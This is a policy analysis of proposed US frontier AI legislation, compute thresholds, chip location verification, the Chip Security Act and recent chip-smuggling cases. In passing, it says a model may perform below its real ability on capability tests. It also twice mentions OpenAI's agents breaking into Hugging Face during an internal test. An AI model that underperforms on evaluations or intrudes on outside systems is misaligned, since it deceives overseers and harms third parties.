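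Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, first proposed a simpler test in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft's main duties fell on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models above 10^26 operations. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the draft would have covered. A developer funded by investors rather than revenue would have had none of these duties. By July the sponsors had added a base tier with no revenue condition, which partly closes that gap.

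Anthropic's own proposal, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would apply to developers of very large models if they have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. This is an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, which requires both. The Act exempts some companies that don't need relief, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor whatever its revenue.

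These thresholds may change. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but its full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act's two tests

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing American cloud price. The secretary of homeland security determines that price. Using the market price keeps a company that owns its chips from avoiding coverage by reporting a low internal cost.

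The bill does not specify which date's price to use. If the secretary used the current price each year, an old model could drop out of coverage just because chips had become cheaper. Using the price on the day training ended would avoid this.

Under the other test, the company that operates the system must offer it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and together with its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a company that launched its first product in January and earned $2 billion from it by December until the following year. Companies that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

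The company must operate the system but need not have trained it. The FRONTIER Act instead places its duties on whoever trained the system.

### Three invented developers

A hypothetical laboratory has $20 billion from investors and no products. It spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million in computing on the assumptions above. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover this laboratory because it neither offers the model nor earns anything from it.

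The FRONTIER Act covers the laboratory, but only in the base tier. Its $6 billion of spending over 36 months is six times the minimum for a large developer, but that tier also depends on gross revenues, and the laboratory has no sales. The public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. While the laboratory keeps its model internal, its main duty is to report serious incidents within 72 hours, though it could still receive an emergency order. The bill does not define "gross revenues", so interest on the laboratory's $20 billion, which would be $800 million a year at 4 per cent, might affect its tier.

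An established company might sell an older model and keep its best one for its own engineers. If it has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over 36 months, it is a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and its duties extend to the unreleased model. Its safety framework must cover decisions about internal use, the outside verifiers must assess the risks of that use, and the company must normally send the government a summary of those risks every three months. This coverage is the bill's clearest advantage, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

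The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear about the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the model, but the text can be read more broadly. The company is already a covered entity if its older product passes both tests, and the bill requires it to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity". The bill defines covered technology only by computing cost, so that phrase could include the unreleased model. The sponsors could settle the question with one sentence. Even if they chose to cover unreleased models, the bill might not apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of such a model, because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

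The last of the three developers publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It used 2 × 10^26 operations, has spent $1.5 billion on AI in 36 months and has earned $40 million from consulting. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under the FRONTIER Act, so the developer must issue a report with the model, but its revenue keeps it in the base tier. If a large technology group owned the developer, the group's revenue would normally put it in a higher tier. However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. This is presumably a drafting error, and the AI Kill Switch Act has a more conventional definition.

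The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover an open-weight developer with only $40 million in revenue. It would cover a cloud company that earns $600 million a year from hosting the same model, even though that company trained nothing. This makes practical sense, because the cloud company can switch off the copies on its own machines, while the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. But the Act would not require anyone to be able to stop a copy on a private server.

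### Arguments over compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are practical because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an official can check the figure against cloud bills or electricity records. Officials can also apply them without first agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. Capability tests are easier to fail on purpose, because a developer that wants a low score can choose weak prompts or stop testing early, and a model may perform below its real ability.

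A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. A single training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million, which almost no university or start-up can afford. Some models above the threshold will be harmless, but including them imposes little burden if their developers only have to publish a report and disclose incidents. A compute threshold is therefore easiest to justify when it triggers light duties and a different test determines the heavy ones. The FRONTIER Act has this structure, but its second test is financial, and a capability test would be more relevant to the danger.

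The main objection to compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. If a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take 3 × 10^25 in 2028 and cost about $42 million at unchanged chip prices. Its developer would fall below the compute thresholds in both bills, even though the model would have the same abilities that justified covering the earlier one.

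A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Or it can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves the results without adding to the training compute. The FRONTIER Act also excludes specialised models of any size, because it covers only models with broad training data and general uses. A system built solely to design proteins would be outside it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, applies fully here.

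The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted, and weigh "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting each level. The official could therefore raise the compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper, to keep the law from covering ordinary companies, but only Congress could lower it to account for better algorithms.

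Letting officials only raise the threshold makes political sense because it assures small developers that no official will bring them in later. Critics of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft feared an agency that could keep extending its own reach. Another argument for the restriction is that older models' abilities grow less dangerous as defenders get better tools. This may be partly true for cyberattacks, since a bank can use a newer model to find and repair the flaws that an older one would exploit. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, and vaccines take far longer to arrive than software patches.

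The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, considering the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and the way developers release their weights. The bill does not limit the direction or size of the changes. This discretion would let officials respond to better algorithms, but it would also let an administration exempt a favoured company or target a disliked one. A safer compromise would leave the money thresholds to Congress and let officials lower the compute threshold only after giving public notice and publishing evidence that smaller models had reached a named dangerous ability.

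## What compute tracking is and how a chip can be located

A compute threshold is of little use unless officials can find out who has crossed it. A developer that wants to avoid attention is unlikely to report its own training run, so advocates of compute tracking want information from the companies that sell chips, the data centres that rent them out, or the chips themselves. They use "tracking" to mean at least five things: a register of chip ownership, location verification, identity checks on cloud customers, reports of large training runs, and mechanisms that verify what a chip is computing.

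### Five kinds of tracking

A chip register is a list of serial numbers and their owners, which would show how many chips each company holds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, create one. BIS already holds licence applications and shipping declarations, but these show the total a company has shipped over the years, not what is in a building today. Resale is the main gap. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. The register would miss any sale that a reseller abroad failed to report.

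Location verification tests whether a chip is in the place its owner reported or the one listed on its export licence. It can show that a chip is still in the right part of the world, but not who is using it or why. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the task as unsolved. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald thought regulators could introduce a check based on response times within about a year.

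Identity checks apply to customers who rent computing power instead of buying chips. The cloud provider finds out who the customer is and who owns it, much as a bank does with a new client. Chip exporters already make such checks on buyers. Under a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, an exporter is also expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether companies from China or other restricted countries own or control them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These checks depend on names and ownership papers, so a convincing front company can pass them. The rule also covers only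 ties to restricted countries, so it would not flag a reckless laboratory in Texas or London.

Reports of large training runs come closest to what the thresholds in the bills measure. A cloud provider can estimate a customer's total from its billing and usage records:

operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that speed. The total is about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the customer rents the same amount from each of five providers, the total passes 10^26, but each provider sees only a fifth of the work. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They class these audits as novel, meaning nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. The total also doesn't show whether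 the customer is training a model or running a finished one for millions of users. And a developer that owns its data centres has no provider to report on it, so officials would have to rely on the developer's own reports, which the Commerce Department proposed to require in 2024.

Verifying what a chip is computing would answer that question directly. In one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits alongside the AI chip and enforces rules on its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because officials could govern the chip remotely wherever it was. This approach is the least mature of the five, and it would not cover any chip sold without the secure processor. Nvidia's current monitoring software reports how hard a chip is working and whether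 its firmware is genuine, but not what the chip is computing.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Most proposals for locating a chip rely on the time it takes to answer a message rather than on a satellite receiver, because satellite signals are weak indoors and people already know how to fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and judged the timing method the most promising. It works because each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity.

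1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which nobody without the key could have produced.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

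Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the general formula:

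r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

Here r is the maximum distance, ρ the round-trip time, c the speed of light and κ the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels.

The chip is usually much nearer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the server doesn't allow for it, the fibre limit is 200 km too high. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that network congestion and indirect routes change the relationship between delay and distance. In an honest test, all these errors make the chip look farther away than it is.

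In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server in Johor, in the south of the country, would be more than 2,000 km from mainland China and more than 900 km from the nearest part of Cambodia. The November rule lists both as restricted countries.

| Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit in fibre | What the light-speed limit rules out |
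|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | Mainland China and Cambodia |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Mainland China only |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Neither |

A quick answer can therefore show that a chip is outside a particular country, but not exactly where it is. A circle with a radius of 1,500 km around Johor includes Singapore, Jakarta, Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City. Officials can narrow the search by using several servers and finding where their circles overlap, but the overlap may still be hundreds of kilometres across.

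A slow response proves almost nothing about a chip's location, because the chip may be far away or next door on a congested network, and an operator can always add delay. Officials would therefore have to make the owner responsible for showing that the chip is where it should be. A chip licensed for Malaysia, for example, would have to respond quickly to a Malaysian server, and officials would investigate if it didn't. They would also have to investigate chips that don't respond at all, which requires a register of the chips that should. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation, because a chip in a shipping crate or warehouse can't respond.

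Capable adversaries can defeat the check by interfering with the network, the servers or the chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this but still rate the method's effectiveness as high, which on their scale means that even well-resourced buyers linked to a state would find it difficult to evade. They say their ratings are judgements, not test results. A rating of "medium" seems fairer until someone has tested the method against a capable adversary. The method may still be worth having, since they estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is very little for a chipmaker of Nvidia's size.

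### Sending an inspector instead

Inspectors who visit a data centre can establish which building the chips are in, how many there are and who runs the site, none of which a timing signal can show. They compare serial numbers with the records and test a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has raised suspicion. Remote video inspections cost less, though AI-generated video makes them easier to fake.

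Inspectors can be fooled too, as American prosecutors allege happened in a 2026 smuggling case. A serial number on a label is weaker evidence than a signature from a running chip, so inspectors should ask for both.

A cheaper option is to ask the owner to send chips to the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already swap out faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

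Random requests can detect large diversions by checking only a few chips. If a company has secretly moved a tenth of its stock and cannot get those chips back in time, a request for 30 chips has a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent, chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has moved only one chip in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The method is therefore better at detecting diversion on the scale needed for a frontier training run than at detecting small-scale smuggling.

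None of this can find an undeclared building. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a fuller trial from 2026, which used 167 landmarks from a public internet measurement network. The test placed an older Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer B200 chip to within 44 km. The landmarks were denser near the B200, so a government that wanted precise results would need servers close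 to the sites it wanted to check. These results are encouraging for identifying a chip's region, but they come from only two chips, and the paper acknowledges that timing alone remains vulnerable to deception.

The trial also replaced the secret key with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of small physical differences that distinguishes one chip from another. Tee and Happel recommend fingerprints in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Their method identified previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Identifying millions of chips as they aged, as a national system would have to do, is much harder.

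Nvidia's deployment is further along than its published testing. In 2025 the company privately demonstrated software that used delays in communicating with its servers to estimate a chip's location, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Data-centre operators install the resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, on their own machines. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program reads power use, temperature, utilisation and faults, and checks daily or on demand that the chips are genuine and their firmware unaltered. The signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. The description covers grouping machines by site but not response times, so outsiders cannot judge from it how well the product would detect a false location.

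At first, operators could decline to use the software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use it. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 140,000 advanced chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, by an estimate in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks. Nvidia has not disclosed what it will do to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

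Accounts also differ on what Nvidia can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. Nvidia says the program sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Either way, a smuggler has no reason to install it. The software can identify the chips of cooperative owners, but someone would then have to compare that list with sales records to find out which chips are missing.

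### From counting chips to finding dangerous projects

Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has reached the wrong country. Safety advocates want to use chip tracking to find dangerous AI projects. This assumes that frontier training takes many specialised chips, that only a few firms make them, that officials can therefore count them, and that the count reveals the dangerous projects.

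Better algorithms weaken the premise that training a powerful model takes a large number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could reach the same ability with about 8,000 chips after two years and 1,000 after five, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre alongside other customers' equipment. The leading developers will probably use the savings to train still larger models, so their training runs should stay visible. Tracking would be much worse at finding a laboratory that was willing to reach a dangerous ability five years after them. Avellar and Grunewald also concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take exceptional amounts of compute.

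Distributed training could escape a register of clusters, but it is less of a problem for a register of chips, because the developer still needs at least as many chips and someone still has to buy them. It does make it harder for officials to tell that the chips are working together, especially if they belong to many owners. The November rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of linked data centres. Its licensing threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule would therefore apply even to the 1,000-chip project above if the customer were a Chinese company.

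The premise that few firms make the chips is true of the most advanced ones, but a register kept by American suppliers would not include chips made in China. The CAIS Action Fund plays down this problem. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, produces only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for one Nvidia model is an estimated 1.8 million a year. That gap suggests that China would struggle to match American industry as a whole, but it might still be able to train one dangerous model. If a Huawei chip did half the useful work assumed above for an Nvidia chip, 200,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, three times the usual threshold. The group also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train on Huawei chips, so raw numbers overstate what the hardware can do today, though that difficulty is unlikely to last.

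Officials also cannot count chips sold before tracking began. If the estimate for 2024 is right and the 140,000 smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, a single owner of them all could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but most will keep working for years if they fail as rarely as the chips at the supercomputing centre. Untracked chips will matter less mainly as newer chips get faster, which may also take years. A law that required tracking only for new chips would therefore miss a large number of chips at first, and one that covered old chips would depend on owners reporting them.

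Even a perfect count would not show whether a cluster of 50,000 chips was training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials did not need a register to know that the company had large clusters, but they did not know what was happening inside its tests. Reports about training runs and tests are therefore more useful than chip locations for overseeing known American developers. A register is more useful for finding a developer that nobody has heard of.

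### Privacy, security and back doors

The privacy objection to location checks is fairly weak, because knowing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore reveals little about anyone. The objection is stronger if the landmark server is very close to the chip, because the measurement can then be precise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the chip could instead measure the delay itself, without identifying itself to the server, and report only that it was in a permitted area. Current chips lack the protections that would make such a report fully trustworthy.

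Customer checks and training reports raise a more serious privacy problem, because a cloud provider, and perhaps a government, learns who is renting how much computing power and for what. The records might reveal a pharmaceutical company's research programme, and an authoritarian government could use them to find a dissident group. Limiting these requirements to very large customers would exempt nearly everyone, since few private individuals rent thousands of chips. The large customers' trade secrets would still need protection, through rules on who may see the records and for how long.

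The security objection is that any program with access to valuable chips and an outside connection gives attackers a new target. Nvidia responds that its program can only read data and that it has published the source code for customers to inspect. This lowers the risk, but attackers could still try to steal the collected data. Some data centres, including military ones, stay off the internet for security, so they cannot answer a landmark server. The CAIS Action Fund would let them use periodic on-site audits instead.

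Nvidia's slogan in the argument over back doors is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way past a device's security, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. After American politicians demanded location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about back doors, and Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had any. Foreign customers who doubt such denials may buy elsewhere.

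Supporters correctly reply that answering a challenge gives nobody control over the chip. The exchange reveals the chip's identity and its rough distance from the server, but the server can't control the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes too far, however, in claiming that the bill of that name, which would require location checks on exported chips, "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes provides only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still choose to install a kill switch, and a later Congress could still require one.

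Some proposals would do more than collect information. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* lists location checks under oversight but also suggests offline licensing, under which a chip would lose some of its usefulness without a valid licence. This could help enforce an export ban or an emergency order, but it would also give the licence issuer, or an attacker who stole the licensing keys, power over a customer's business. Foreign buyers could therefore reasonably ask whether a location check is the first step towards such a system. Lawmakers who want only the location check could address this concern by prohibiting remote disabling.

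## Compute tracking in federal rules and bills

The federal government has already tried to require American developers to report what they were training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten national security. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the finished weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Anyone who held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

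Until Commerce set its own definitions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. The lower threshold partly addressed an objection Newsom later raised to SB 1047, that small specialised models can also be dangerous. The order also covered clusters whose machines were in one data centre and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 chips of the H100's speed. A developer could have trained a covered model on a smaller cluster that nobody had to report, since 30,000 such chips at 40 per cent utilisation can pass 10^26 operations in about 96 days. Officials would then have learned of the run only from the developer.

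The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial output for national defence and collect information about the industries that supply it. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software. That objection is weaker against a reporting requirement than it would be against a licensing requirement, because the act expressly allows the government to survey industry. But the power to survey does not include the power to act on the results. A developer that reported an alarming test result would have met its duty in full, and Commerce would have needed some other authority to make it stop.

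In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover large training runs and clusters that a company planned for the next six months. Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule, and three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order. A later president could revive the reporting requirement under the same act, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

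The cloud-customer rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. Only the training reports depended on Biden's order, so its revocation removed their legal basis. The identity checks remained legally possible but unfinished.

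Under Commerce's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, an operator may need a licence if it starts using covered chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further and let Commerce license remote access to the chips. The 2024 cloud proposal and these later measures all concern foreign customers, so none covers an American laboratory renting chips in Virginia.

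### The Chip Security Act and its versions

Congress has approached compute tracking through chip exports. Reps. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored a Senate version. The original text would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Two months later, a redraft doubled that time and listed other ways to comply (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

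| | Original bill, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Text offered for the defence bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Permitted methods | Location verification, by means left to Commerce | Audits, certifications, timing checks or others | Much the same list |
| Reports of diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them when a check fails |
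| Later study of what chips are computing | Yes | Apparently struck out | No |

The last row covers the part of the original bill that would have come closest to helping a safety regulator oversee AI development. It would have had Commerce study "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of chips that smugglers had obtained.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026, by a voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Under the committee's text, as described in CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters would have to build in security mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". This was looser than the 2025 bill, which demanded location verification, because Commerce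 could accept an audit or a signed statement instead. Some supporters kept describing the older version. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion article published that April, said the act "would require location verification for advanced AI chips".

The fullest recent text of the bill is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on 28 June as an addition to the House defence bill. It covers chips and computers that fall in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware and are designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network switches. When someone ships a covered product abroad or transfers it within a foreign country, the product must have a mechanism that lets officials verify whether it has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That term means a country under an American arms embargo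 or any other country that the commerce secretary names.

The June text is narrower than the 2025 drafts. The July redraft required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on its licence, that its user had changed, or that someone had tried to tamper with it. Under the June text, a chip that moves from Malaysia to Thailand without permission need not trigger anything until it goes on to China. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia need not trigger anything either, because they have not moved. Commerce would have to consider illegal access in its first study, but the main duty mentions only diversion.

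The secretary could choose among several methods, including periodic audits or stocktakes at the approved site and timing checks by a landmark server, and could vary them by region or company. The secretary could also accept periodic attestations from a company headquartered in the United States, provided it keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Frankfurt might sign a statement instead of installing anything. That seems a reasonable way to reduce the burden on a firm with a great deal to lose, though officials would be relying on the company's word rather than an independent check.

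Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. If Trump signed the text on 31 December 2026, the proposal would be due in late September 2027 and the final rule three months later. That leaves little time to consult the public on a technology that nobody has publicly tested against a capable adversary. The first rule would also have to use techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment, so it could not require a better check invented during 2027. Commerce would review possible improvements within two years, then annually for three more years. It could order stronger mechanisms up to two years after a review, so the first upgrade might not arrive until the end of 2030.

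The enforcement power most useful to advocates of tracking would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and make designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors supply the information. That would be the register Avellar and Grunewald want, at least for exports. But the act would not require the record, so the secretary could decline to keep one. The secretary could also waive the act's requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The grounds would be that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from uncovered foreign chips.

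### Into the defence bill

Huizenga had tried this route a year earlier. In August 2025, he drafted the bill as an amendment to the previous National Defense Authorization Act, but the amendment did not become law (Huizenga, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). Nvidia spent that autumn fighting another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before any went to China. With White House support, Nvidia's lobbyists got negotiators to remove the act from the package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

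By mid-July 2026, Senate leaders planned to put the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the defence bill, according to a news item reproduced in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

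Accounts differ on where the bill stood in November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate version already included all three measures. Kasanmascheff, describing the bill's status on 23 November, called the chip restrictions a proposed Senate amendment and found nothing comparable in the House-passed bill. Kasanmascheff's account fits better with July's plan for a manager's amendment. Either way, House and Senate negotiators had to agree on a common text, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised versions. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. The administration had not endorsed the three bills, though the White House had contributed language to the AI Overwatch Act.

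On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Eastland, who cited anonymous sources on the private talks. The sources said the bills had changed little. Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so the choice of methods had apparently survived. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century, so the act is more likely to become law than any of the frontier AI bills.

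The Senate had already passed a companion measure separately. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act went through without objection on 20 May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). It would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the government collects. Commerce would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not retaliate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version in April, along with the MATCH Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, but the full House had not acted when the Senate voted. Such a scheme could work well alongside location checks, because a warehouse clerk may know that the paperwork is false long before a server detects that a chip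 has stopped responding.

### What the smuggling cases show

A week before the March committee vote, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The Washington Examiner, quoting the department, reports that prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers containing controlled chips to buyers in China. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

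If these claims are true, they are directly relevant to which method Commerce should choose. An auditor who counted boxes and read labels could have passed that warehouse. A timing check would have exposed the dummy servers, because they cannot sign a challenge with a chip's secret key. An auditor who insisted on switching on a random sample would also have exposed them. The Chip Security Act would allow either kind of audit, so Commerce would have to specify in its regulations what an audit involves.

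Federal prosecutors in Georgia brought a smaller case the same month, charging a Chinese national and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand in 2023. NTD reported that one defendant ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a California supplier, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip. The Washington Examiner reported 600 chips worth $170 million, but that would be more than $280,000 a chip, far above the usual price, so NTD's version is more plausible. If each of the 600 servers held eight chips, a common design, the order included 4,800. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips would need about 20 months to perform 10^26 operations, so one scheme of this size would not by itself equip a frontier developer. Prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025 that they had shut down another network and taken two Chinese nationals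 into custody.

The Megaspeed case has gone further in that the government has acted against the company. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre business and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Officials can list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe it threatens American security or foreign policy, so a listing is weaker evidence than a conviction.

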